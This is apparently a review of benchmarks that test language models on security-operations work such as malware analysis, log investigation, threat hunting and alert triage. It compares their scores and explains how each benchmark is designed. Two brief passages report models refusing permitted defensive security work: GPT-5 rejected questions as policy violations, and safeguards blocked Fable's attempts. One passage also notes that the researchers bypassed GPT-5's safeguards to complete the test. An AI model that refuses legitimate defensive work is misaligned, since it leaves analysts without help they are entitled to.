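CyberSOCEval also reports a score with partial credit, the Jaccard score, which is the number of options in both the model's answer and the key divided by the number in either. The answer A, B, D and E shares three options with the key out of four in total, so it scores 0.75. Answering only A and B would score 2/3, and answering only C would still score zero.

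Partial credit, however, rewards a model for selecting too many options. Selecting all five here would score 0.6. Across the malware set, a model that always selected every option would get almost no question exactly right but would still average about 0.26 in partial credit, assuming nine options per question, as Deason and colleagues do for their guessing estimates.

The Jaccard score also doesn't distinguish between adding a wrong answer and leaving out a correct one. Adding E might lead an analyst to investigate a password theft that didn't happen. Leaving out D could be worse, since the antivirus software would stay off.

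### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The malware scores published in September 2025 ranged from about 15% to 28%, as Cyber Security News reported. A Microsoft team later found a bug in the benchmark's code, and the corrected range is 23% to 34%. SentinelLABS's review still uses the old figures. On threat-intelligence reports, the models scored between 43% and 53%. They scored 5 to 10 points higher when given the text of the reports instead of images.

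Few questions depended on the images, but one asked about a screenshot containing malicious QR codes. All six models answered it correctly from the page images, but only OpenAI's o3 did so from the text alone. Three got it wrong when given both, perhaps because they relied too much on the text.

Deason and colleagues were surprised that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did little better than other models. They suggest that the reasoning models' training contained too little security analysis. But the models they compared also differed in ways other than whether they reason.

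Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small security model, alias3-micro, on 478 of the malware questions. It got 20.7% exactly right when it answered immediately and 25.7% when it could reason briefly first. Reasoning seems to have helped somewhat, but the model was still far from solving the benchmark.

The largest model that Mayoral-Vilches tested on the malware questions, alias3-max, has about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It answered 30.3% of the questions exactly right and had an average Jaccard score of 0.573. On the roughly 70% it did not get exactly right, its average overlap with the answer key was therefore about 0.39. Exact-match scoring misses a good deal of this partial knowledge, but the typical wrong answer had more wrong with it than one stray option.

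These scores are no better than those from 2025, but they come mostly from models made by Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics, and don't include the leading models of 2026. Those models may score well above 30%, given how quickly scores on CyberGym rose.

### Knowledge scores and practical skill

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined existing security exams with practical tasks to test whether exam scores predict how well a model does practical work. If they did, there would be no need to build expensive simulated networks. The exams were CyberMetric, two parts of CTIBench and SecEval, which has over 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The practical tasks included CTF puzzles, ten small cyber ranges and contests in which agents attack each other's machines while defending their own. The benchmark also included a test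 of how well models find personal data in text.

The table gives percentage scores for the four models tested on both the exams and the Cybench puzzles. Alias Robotics, which produced the benchmark, also made alias1 and alias0.

| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89 | 72 | 31 | 50 |
| alias0 | 88 | 78 | 14 | 30 |
| Qwen3 32B | 88 | 71 | 10 | not reported |
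| GPT-5 | 87 | 70 | 28 | 60 |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues emphasise the drop from knowledge to practice. The model alias1, for example, scored 89% on CyberMetric but 31% on Cybench. The size of that drop doesn't mean much by itself, because it depends on how hard the Cybench puzzles are. It has also shrunk as models have improved, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench task it was given.

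The models ranked differently on the exams and the practical tests. GPT-5 had the lowest score on both exams in the table and the highest on the ranges. The model with the best SecEval score, alias0, solved fewer than half as many Cybench puzzles as alias1. All four models were within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but their Cybench scores differed by a factor of three. Four models are too few to rule out a connection, and GPT-5's lead over alias1 was only one range out of ten. Still, the exam results would have been little help in judging these four models' practical skill.

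This fits what Patir and colleagues found in secure coding, where models answered questions about the principles far better than they applied them. However, most of CAIBench's practical tasks involve attack, so these results don't settle whether exam scores predict skill at investigating alerts.

Comparing exam scores from different studies is also unreliable. GPT-5 scored 61% on CTIBench's CWE task in CAIBench but 73% in tests by Yang and colleagues. The prompts differed, and the selection of questions may have too. The grading method can also affect scores. Yang and colleagues' grader checked only the last line of each response, and a security model called DeepHat lost many marks because it didn't put its answers there.

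### Finding the evidence

SentinelLABS argues that these benchmarks leave out the hardest part of an analyst's job. Before the model sees a question, somebody has already decided what to ask, collected the relevant evidence and removed everything else. An analyst has to choose which logs to search and which alerts to ignore, and may need to say "I don't know yet" and look for more evidence. The benchmarks don't let a model ask for more evidence, and a wrong answer only lowers its score.

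One of CyberSOCEval's experiments supports this criticism. Deason and colleagues cut the sandbox reports down to a few important fields and found no significant change in any model's score. The shortened reports still included the sandbox's verdict on the file, the name of the malware family and a list of ATT&CK techniques, so another tool had already done much of the interpretation that an analyst might want from the model.

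SentinelLABS's summary goes too far in saying that all current benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models. CyberSOCEval uses them only to write and check questions, and a fixed rule marks the answers, as SentinelLABS acknowledges later. The questions could still be easier for Llama models, which helped write them. Deason and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and tried to reduce it through human editing.

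They also accept that multiple-choice questions are less realistic than real work, but defend them because the results are repeatable and easy to interpret. The tests run automatically and don't need an expert to mark them. With 609 questions, a score of 30% has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the best 2025 models on the malware questions from the worst, but not models ranked next to each other.

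Deason and colleagues offer CyberSOCEval scores as a way to compare models, and expect companies to build further tests from their own data. They don't claim that a model scoring 30% would be right 30% of the time in a company's SOC. Comparing models with CyberSOCEval seems reasonable as long as buyers treat it as a first filter. Comparing them with CyberMetric is harder to defend, because a small model from 2025 scores so close to a much larger one.

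*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, describes a more realistic test of work with threat reports called CyberThreat-Eval. Models decide which of 488 articles are relevant, follow leads across 55 web pages and draft a structured report. Human analysts must judge the results on criteria such as factual accuracy and whether a defender could act on them.

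No model met the standard for operational use, although the review also cites research in which GPT-4o beat human experts on structured knowledge questions. CyberThreat-Eval's marking criteria haven't been fully published, so outsiders can't easily tell how high that standard was.

CyberSOCEval's developers want to add incident response and triage, but they expect the answer key to be hard to write. Analysts can reasonably disagree about which threat to deal with first, and the right choice depends on the business they are protecting. A past intrusion is easier to turn into a test because its facts are fixed, even when the model has to search for them. ExCyTIn-Bench has agents query stored logs, and SentinelLABS considers it the closest to real security work among the benchmarks it reviewed.

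## Investigating recorded intrusions

The telemetry from a past attack is usually too large to read in full, so an agent answering questions about the attack must first work out where to look.

### Eight attacks on a fictional company

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft created to demonstrate its security products. The company has accounts, email and everyday activity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the monitoring a real customer would have. The researchers imitated eight real attacks there, including a 2021 ransomware campaign and a 2024 takeover of business email accounts. The shortest lasted 11 minutes and the longest more than five days.

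The telemetry fills 57 database tables, which cover sign-ins, email, network traffic, the programs that ran on each computer and alerts from Microsoft's detection tools. On average, an agent has about 365,000 rows to search per attack.

The researchers first had a language model read about an attack and write questions, but the questions were generic, and some had no definite answer. For each attack, they then built a graph that links every alert to the evidence named in it, such as an account, a computer or an internet address. Two alerts that contain the same account name are connected through that account. Analysts investigate in much the same way, taking a name from one alert and looking for it elsewhere.

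To create a question, a program picks two alerts. A language model receives the first alert and two pieces of evidence linked to it as background, and one piece of evidence linked to the second alert as the answer. It then writes a question that leads from the background to the answer. The shortest route through the graph is the reference solution. This method can produce 7,542 questions, 589 of which form the test set.

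### From a sign-in to an outside address

Suppose an intruder has stolen the password of an employee called Tom. The question might mention an alert at 10:04 about an unusual sign-in from an address in Singapore, add that a suspicious program later ran on one of the company's computers, and ask which outside address the program contacted. The route through the graph would be:

1. The sign-in alert leads to Tom's account.
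2. Tom's account leads to an alert about a remote login to a laptop.
3. The laptop leads to an alert about the program, which names the outside address.

The agent starts without information about what the tables contain, so it first queries the database for their names and columns. It then finds Tom's account by searching the sign-in records for the Singapore address, the laptop by searching for the account, and the program by searching for the laptop. It can take a different route as long as it reaches the right answer. In the main test, the agent has 25 steps, and each query returns at most 15 rows.

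A correct answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong, the grader gives partial credit for any intermediate findings in it. The last finding before the answer, here the laptop, is worth 0.4, and each earlier one is worth 0.4 times as much as the one after it, so Tom's account is worth 0.16. An agent that names both but gives the wrong outside address scores 0.56. The grader checks only the submitted answer, so an agent that found the laptop but didn't mention it would get no credit for it.

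Most questions are shorter than this one. In about 70% of the test set, a single piece of evidence connects the two alerts.

GPT-4o marks the answers, because agents often put the answer in a sentence or give an email address instead of a username. The researchers checked 163 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. But the marking rules are fairly lenient, since an answer that names two accounts can count as correct if one of them is right. Of the 599 questions in the current public test set, 567 have answers in a fixed format. *CT0* (2026), a later study, drew its questions from these and compared the text directly, which shows that a judge model isn't essential.

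### Scores on ExCyTIn-Bench

In the first version of the study, the models averaged 0.249 and the best scored 0.368, according to SentinelLABS. Scores have since risen a good deal. The table combines results from Wu and colleagues with GPT-5 results from Microsoft (2025) and SC Media.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |
| o4-mini | 0.368 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.375 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
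| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.562 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

These averages include partial credit, so Claude Opus 4.5 answered at most 61% of the questions correctly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

Some of the difficulty lies in writing database queries, which has little to do with security. Models whose queries ran without errors more often also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.86. This may partly reflect general ability, but an agent can't find the intruder if it can't write a valid query for an unfamiliar database.

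Scores also depend heavily on the alerts. When the researchers removed the alert tables to simulate an attack that the detection tools had missed, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alert tables, its score rose to 0.459, because the questions come from those tables and the raw logs were mostly a distraction.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 0.260 to 0.354, and allowing up to three attempts raised it to 0.563. However, the grader signalled whether the agent needed another attempt, and a company investigating a new intrusion has no known answers to check against. Microsoft noted in October 2025 that new models hadn't surpassed 0.563, but those models had only one attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 has since surpassed it, also with one attempt.

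### Breaking an investigation into steps

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, which gives agents files that an investigator might collect after an attack, rather than database tables. The files include copies of a computer's memory, recordings of network traffic, malicious programs and phishing emails. The benchmark has 25 scenarios with 229 questions, adapted from websites that train junior analysts, and a separate set of alerts to triage. The agent works from a command line and can install extra tools.

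The researchers tested 11 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Scenarios fully solved (of 25) | Average share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7.0% |

A scenario has about nine questions, and solving it means answering all of them correctly. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an independent 82% chance of answering each question correctly, it would solve about 17% of the scenarios, or four. It solved eight, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in certain scenarios. One reason is that later questions often depend on earlier ones. An agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer the questions about what the PDF does.

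GPT-5 rejected some of these defensive questions as policy violations, so the researchers bypassed its safeguards to complete the test. Its score therefore measures the model's ability rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

Solutions to the training exercises are public, so the researchers reworded the scenarios and renamed the files. They also tested the models on newer network-traffic exercises, published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of those questions and GPT-4o 37%, compared with 69% and 51% on SIABench's own network scenarios. Jajodia and colleagues see little sign of contamination. The newer exercises may be harder, but the lower scores could also mean that the models had some help from memory on SIABench's scenarios.

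To find out how much the harness contributed, the researchers changed one part of it at a time. The agent normally receives a scenario's questions one by one. When it received them all together, GPT-5's scores fell by 11 to 15 percentage points in every category.

Two other parts of the harness mattered mainly for older models. The harness normally summarizes each tool's output before the model sees it. Without these summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its context window in seven scenarios and GPT-4o did so in eleven. GPT-5, which has a larger context window, never did. Without summaries, it scored slightly better on malware but worse on memory dumps and network traffic, where the tools produce a lot of output. Telling the model to reason before each action raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's malware score from 35% to 69% but made no significant difference for GPT-5.

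CyberTeam goes further and fixes the order of the work. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides the response to a threat into 30 linked tasks in four stages: identifying who is behind the threat, analysing what they did, judging how urgent it is and recommending a response. Each task uses some of nine predefined operations, such as extracting names, retrieving documents and summarising, and the results feed into later tasks. The model still chooses which tasks to perform at each stage.

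Although the researchers call this threat hunting, the models don't search telemetry. They work from written information in 23 vulnerability databases and threat-intelligence sources.

On five response tasks, the workflow raised GPT-5.1's scores by 2 to 11 percentage points over the best ordinary prompting method. The score for writing a patch rose from 78% to 89%, while the score for choosing a response plan rose only from 90.5% to 92.7%. In choosing a plan, an answer counted as correct if any of the model's top ten plans was suitable.

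The improvement may come more from the retrieved information than from the fixed order. In one example, GPT-5.1 worked through the problem step by step without the workflow and gave only generic advice about a ransomware group. With the workflow, it retrieved a government advisory on that group and gave specific advice. An analyst could give the model the same advisory without adopting the rest of the workflow.

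The workflow also didn't protect the models from misleading reports. Randomly changing 10% of the text reduced their performance by less than 5%, but paraphrases that subtly changed the meaning reduced it much more.

### Suspicious names and harmless logs

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests models on investigations where an analyst has already narrowed the search to a few minutes of activity on one machine. Its benchmark, AuditBench, uses audit logs, the detailed records that Windows and Linux keep of what each program does. The models read the whole log in sections of a few hundred lines or more and can't run queries.

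AuditBench has 51 scenarios, 15 of which contain only harmless activity. One task is to decide whether a log shows an attack. In the other three, the model looks for specific behaviour:

- *persistence*, where an intruder arranges to keep access
- *lateral movement*, where the intruder moves to another machine
- *exfiltration*, where data leaves the system

On the first task, which used logs from a public US military research dataset, all five models detected all five attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless log sections, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Lateral movement was harder to find, and the best model found 7 of 19 instances in the same dataset.

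Larger models weren't consistently better. The researchers converted the logs to a compact format in which each line records one program doing one thing to one object. On the converted logs from the researchers' own machines, the best of three smaller models beat the best of two larger ones on three of the four tasks. GPT-5 mini had an F1 score of 0.80 on persistence, compared with 0.57 for GPT-5. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because each task had only five attacks and there were more small models to choose from. With the original logs, the best larger model won on three of the four tasks.

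The compact format greatly shortens the logs, reducing one Windows log from 1.2 million lines to about 5,200. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the compact format on every task, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the original logs on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. Gemini's F1 score on persistence was 1.00 with the original logs and 0.47 with the compact ones.

Results usually improved with a revised prompt that described the behaviour to look for in more detail and ruled out some common false alarms. With compact logs, it raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score on exfiltration from 0.12 to 0.62. The researchers wrote the prompt after studying errors on some of the test scenarios, so the improvement might be smaller on new logs. On recognising attacks, the revised prompt helped Llama 4 Maverick but made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse.

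The researchers also examined the 19 false alarms shared by at least four of the five models. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. Several models treated a harmless scheduled task as an attempt to destroy evidence because it was called "clear_logs". In 17 of the 19, the models flagged the sequence of events as suspicious. Four cases, such as a change to an email spam filter's settings, were ambiguous and might have concerned a human analyst too.

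Most false alarms came from only one or two of the models, including 350 with the compact logs. Requiring several models to agree could therefore remove many of them, but it could also remove real attacks that only one model detected.

### Five runs on the same logs

Most scores in this section come from a single run. SentinelLABS criticises ExCyTIn-Bench for not reporting how much its results might vary. Talos, Cisco's security research group, ran 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting five times each on one set of logs.

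The logs held about 80,000 artificial records of a company's activity. Talos told the models that the records might be real and asked for a score from 0 (real) to 100 (artificial). In each run, the same model played four kinds of analyst, and Talos averaged their scores. The table shows some results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

| Model and reasoning setting | Median score | Range over five runs | Cost per run |
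|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, Ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | $55.48 |
| Sol, Max | 90.00 | 88.75–92.75 | $53.88 |
| Sol, XHigh | 92.75 | 92.00–95.75 | $38.55 |
| Sol, High | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | $28.58 |
| Sol, Low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | $5.45 |
| Luna, Low | 58.25 | 46.00–74.00 | $0.39 |

A single run could be misleading. Sol's worst run on High scored 70.25, below its median on Low, and Luna's runs on Low differed by as much as 28 points.

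More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores. Sol generally improved, although it did worse on Max than on the cheaper XHigh setting. Luna's scores fell as reasoning effort increased, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points from Medium to High, then lost 9.5 at the next setting. On ExCyTIn-Bench, however, GPT-5 gained almost 19 points between low and high reasoning. Planning may help more in a search that takes many steps, but the tests used different models, so it is hard to know.

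Extra effort also made some models less likely to produce a usable answer. On its Max setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in the wrong format in 15 of 29 attempts. Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of the comparison because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even though Talos used an account with relaxed restrictions for security professionals.

Talos chose this task because it requires techniques similar to a real investigation's and produces a single score. But Talos never gave the models real logs, so a model that labeled everything artificial would have scored 100. The test is better evidence of how much results vary than of which models investigate best.

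### How much a question gives away

Any question written in advance reveals to the agent that an attack happened. SentinelLABS criticizes the use of such ready-made questions, even in ExCyTIn-Bench, because nobody asks the agent to "run this incident to ground".

Some of the results support the objection. When Wu and colleagues replaced the logs of a single attack with 44 days of logs covering all eight attacks, GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.260 to 0.248. They think this is because the questions tend to mention times, so the agent knows which part of the logs to search. The questions also come from alerts, so they can't test whether an agent would notice something that the detection tools missed.

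Jajodia and colleagues tried to remove such hints from SIABench. One original question asked for the address of a PHP file (a type of web page) that the attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for PHP files and gave an address. When the reworded question asked only whether the attacker had visited any file, the model searched for other file types and found nothing.

Removing a hint could also help. GPT-4o-mini was asked which address had scanned the network, proceeded as if there had been a scan, and picked the wrong machine. When the question was whether there was any evidence of a scan, it searched for the pattern a scan leaves and found the right machine. These are single examples, but they show that a small change in wording can change the result. The researchers accept that their questions still guide the agent, and argue that this suits a test of junior analysts, who often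 work on specific questions from senior colleagues.

Answers to fixed questions can be scored more exactly than a long report, and a series of questions can also show where an investigation went wrong. For example, if an agent finds the malicious file but can't tell what it does, better searching won't help.

An agent can get similar feedback on a more open task if the researchers have a complete record of the attack. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses all eight ExCyTIn attacks and others from two more collections to test whether agents can reconstruct the attacker's full sequence of actions. It scores separately whether an agent saw the evidence, grouped it into steps and ordered the steps. The best system completed 39.6% of the 849 steps without an earlier failure.

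The separate scores revealed different weaknesses. In long attacks with little irrelevant data, Llama 4 Scout saw evidence for 91% of the steps but scored only 0.18 for grouping it, while GPT-5.5 saw evidence for 94% and scored 0.81. Larger models had more trouble putting the evidence in order. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), another test of open-ended investigation, 11 models found enough evidence for 44% of the attacker actions that the logs could reveal, but cited enough to support only 25%. Scoring only the final answers would not have shown that the models had found evidence they didn't cite.

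Open-ended reconstruction removes many of the hints but still reveals that there is an attack to find. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) distinguishes answering a question, as ExCyTIn requires, from deciding whether to dismiss or escalate an alert. The difference matters for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught every attack in AuditBench's public dataset but also flagged most of the harmless log sections.

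## Hunting for threats and triaging alerts

On an ordinary shift, an analyst doesn't know whether anyone has broken in. A threat hunter may find nothing because there is no threat, and an alert that needs triage is probably harmless.

### Hunting through raw Windows logs

Some tests of threat hunting and detection give the model a lot of help. CyberTeam, by Meng and colleagues, breaks the work into guided tasks. *HIDBench* (2026), which tests intrusion detection on individual computers, gives the model only the logged activity from around each attack, because complete logs are too large for a model to read.

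*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) removes most of this help. It uses recordings of 106 real attack procedures on Windows machines. A program combines recordings into a longer campaign, shifts the times and disguises the names, so that a model can't simply rely on having memorized the original. The result is a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records.

According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the agent gets a threat briefing and up to 50 database queries, but no questions to answer. It has to submit the exact timestamp of each malicious event as a flag. For example, an agent might look for programs that rarely run, notice one that reads saved passwords, search for other activity by the same account and find a login to a second computer. It would then submit the times of both events.

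The answer key comes from Sigma rules, patterns that defenders write to detect known kinds of malicious activity. To pass, a model must find at least half of the malicious events in every tactic. A tactic is the ATT&CK catalogue's term for an attacker's goal at one stage, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Chona and colleagues consider this pass mark the minimum for letting a model work unsupervised.

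None of the five models tested on 26 campaigns passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. It reached the 50% mark on 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't reach it on any.

All three researchers are connected to Simbian, a company that sells AI agents for SOC work. Simbian also published a wider test of 11 models, with more than 880 runs. Black Hat MEA gives results for three of them:

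| Model | Coverage score | Flags found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | 1.44% | $0.19 |

*Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) reports that none of the models passed and that every one missed entire categories of attack. Some also treated the task as finished and stopped before using all their queries. A model attacking a system can tell when an exploit has worked, but a model hunting for threats gets no signal that it has found the last intruder.

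### Four per cent or forty-six

Williams describes the coverage score as the average share of attack evidence that a model found per tactic. The score can be ten times as high as the share of flags because some actions leave far more records than others. Suppose an intruder creates one administrator account and copies 999 files, each with its own log record. An agent that finds the new account and ten of the copied files has found 1.1% of the events. Its coverage score is about 50%, the average of 100% for one tactic and 1% for the other.

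The higher figure is probably closer to what matters to a company, because once an agent has found the new account, an analyst can trace what the account did without a list of 999 timestamps. Even so, an average of 46% with whole categories missing would leave many intruders unnoticed.

A more serious weakness of the answer key is that a program running the same Sigma rules on the logs should find almost every flag, and many SOCs already run rules like these automatically. Hunters are most useful for finding what the rules miss, but an agent that found such an event here would get no credit. So the benchmark tests whether a model can find known kinds of attack without the tools SOCs normally use to find them.

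The pass mark also doesn't limit false alarms, and every campaign contains an attack. It's unclear how well a human hunter would do with 50 queries.

Ambuj Kumar, Simbian's chief executive and one of the benchmark's authors, told Williams that models need a sophisticated harness and that Simbian has reached 95% accuracy for its customers with some of these techniques. The tests used a simple harness, so a better one might well raise the scores. But the 95% isn't comparable with those scores, because accuracy is a poor measure when most alerts are harmless.

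All 11 models date from April 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI's Astra models took over AISI's hardest simulated network. Newer models would probably do better at threat hunting too, but skill at attack is only indirect evidence of this. Sec-ACE also scores models on threat hunting, among other security tasks.

### Hunting from a single clue

Agents do much better when they have a starting point. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one brief alert, such as a warning about a suspicious email to a named employee. The agent must then work out the full extent of the attack by searching the simulated records of a company with thousands of employees. The benchmark's 74 attack scenarios last from minutes to several days.

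The simulator also adds harmless activity that resembles an attack, including late-night work, bulk file copying, clusters of failed logins and sign-ins from abroad. A sign-in from abroad uses an unknown device and a plausible foreign address. To distinguish it from a sign-in with a stolen password, the agent has to consider who the employee is and what they normally do.

Five agent designs found 82% to 88% of the attack's addresses, domains and other indicators, but only 61% to 72% of the indicators they reported were correct. A company that blocked everything they reported would also block many harmless addresses.

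Adding noise lowered precision only slightly in a test of one design on one company. Tripling the number of harmless look-alikes lowered it from 0.69 to 0.67, and tripling the total number of events lowered it to 0.65. The main difficulty may be judging the evidence rather than searching through more of it.

These scores aren't directly comparable with Simbian's, because Amouyal and colleagues count distinct indicators rather than every malicious event. They work for Legion Security, a security vendor. Every alert in the benchmark belongs to a real attack, so the agents never have to decide whether to close one.

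### One alert and a live SIEM

ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tests that decision. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in a working SOC. The recording includes an attacker scanning a website for hidden pages and weaknesses and later trying to gain administrator rights.

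The agent receives one alert and must dismiss or escalate it. It chooses what evidence to gather, and can search for related alerts, look up a user or an address, count how often something happens and check for unusual patterns. The test set has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

The researchers ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with five common ways of organising an agent's work. In *Direct-Prompt*, the agent makes up to three searches and then decides. In *ReAct*, it uses each result to guide the next search. *Self-Consistency* runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote. In *Self-Refine*, the agent criticises and revises its own decision. In *Chain-of-Verification*, it writes questions to check its decision and answers them before revising.

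The simplest method had the best F1 score, 0.744, but dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The more elaborate methods cost more and dismissed more attack alerts. The table includes AIDA, a system the researchers designed after studying these failures.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Self-Consistency | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 70.2% | 33,438 |
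| AIDA | 3.1% | 33,942 |

Many of the mistakes began with a search that found nothing. When none of ReAct's searches returned any records, it dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents tended to treat an empty result as evidence that nothing had happened, although it may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or name.

Asking a model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but reversed 132. With Self-Refine, the model mostly changed correct dismissals into false alarms, often without examining any new evidence, while with Chain-of-Verification it mostly dismissed real attacks that it had first identified correctly.

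Four of the five methods also retrieved less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may never be looked at again.

### A second opinion before closing an alert

AIDA divides the work among three agents. The first investigates and proposes a decision. The second looks for problems with the proposal, using the evidence but without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires either a positive reason to think it is harmless or a thorough search.

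In one case, the investigator saw seven successful email logins by the same user within three minutes and suggested they were an attack. The reviewer pointed out that they all came from one internal address, with no failed attempts, as they would if an email program kept reconnecting. The judge correctly closed the alert. Across the full test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times and was right every time.

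AIDA's F1 score was 0.958, and it escalated 18.4% of alerts. Processing each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so 10,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $1,100. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, did as well as GPT-4.1 on a subset of 300 alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size as the Qwen model, had an F1 score of only 0.098.

On the same 300 alerts, the investigator scored 0.917 alone and the full system scored 0.952, so most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the debate. The investigator's instructions may matter more. The investigator is told that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, and that the alert itself is often the only evidence of scanning, which accounts for nearly all the attack alerts in the test.

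A bigger problem with the test is that two rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, according to the researchers' breakdown. A one-line program that escalated those alerts and closed all the others would have an F1 score of 0.99, higher than AIDA's. The agents couldn't know this, since they saw one alert at a time and were never told the right answers. But the test offers little evidence that AIDA can separate malicious web errors from the harmless ones that any busy website produces.

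A smaller test on a different recording is somewhat reassuring. Of the recording's 337 alerts, 20 came from an attack that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised only two false alarms. But both recordings come from the same collection, so the result may not carry over to a company with different software and detection rules.

### Similar error rates, fewer real attacks

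SIABench includes an alert test as well as its questions about past incidents. In each task, the model gets one network alert and a recording of about 10,000 packets, and must decide whether the alert is real or false. One set has 50 real alerts and 50 false ones, and the other has 5 real and 30 false. The table shows the results of Jajodia and colleagues, with precision calculated from their counts.

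| Model | Even set: real alerts caught (of 50) | False alerts accepted (of 50) | Precision | Uneven set: real alerts caught (of 5) | False alerts accepted (of 30) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 4 | 93% | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 8 | 85% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 18 | 70% | 4 | 16 | 20% |

All four models caught a larger share of the real alerts than GPT-4.1 did on ALERT-BENCH with any of the five common methods, probably in part because their task supplies the relevant recording and leaves the agent much less to search. All but GPT-5 were worse at rejecting false alerts. GPT-4.1 with Direct-Prompt wrongly escalated only about 1 of ALERT-BENCH's 1,022 harmless alerts.

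Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted similar shares of the false alerts in the even set (8%) and the uneven one (10%), but its precision fell from 93% to 57% because real alerts were rarer in the uneven set. Precision falls for the same reason with warnings about vulnerable code. The 57% figure is rough because the uneven set had only five real alerts.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model catches 95% of real attacks and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts. If *p* is the share of alerts that are real, its precision is

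precision = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

For 10,000 alerts, that gives:

| Share of alerts that are real | Real alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The model is equally good in every row. To regain 95% precision when 1 alert in 100 is real, it would have to escalate only about 1 in 2,000 harmless alerts, instead of 1 in 20. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about earlier detection software and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance.

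A precision or F1 score for triage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the test alerts were real attacks. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts were real, and AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. If its error rates stayed the same in a SOC where 1 alert in 100 was real, its precision would fall from 95% to about 45%. Even at that precision, it might greatly help analysts who now check every alert themselves.

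The proportion of real attacks among alerts affects people too. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an experiment in which one group practised on alerts that were 52% real and another on alerts that were 12% real. Both groups then judged a set that was 32% real, and the first group caught more of the real attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

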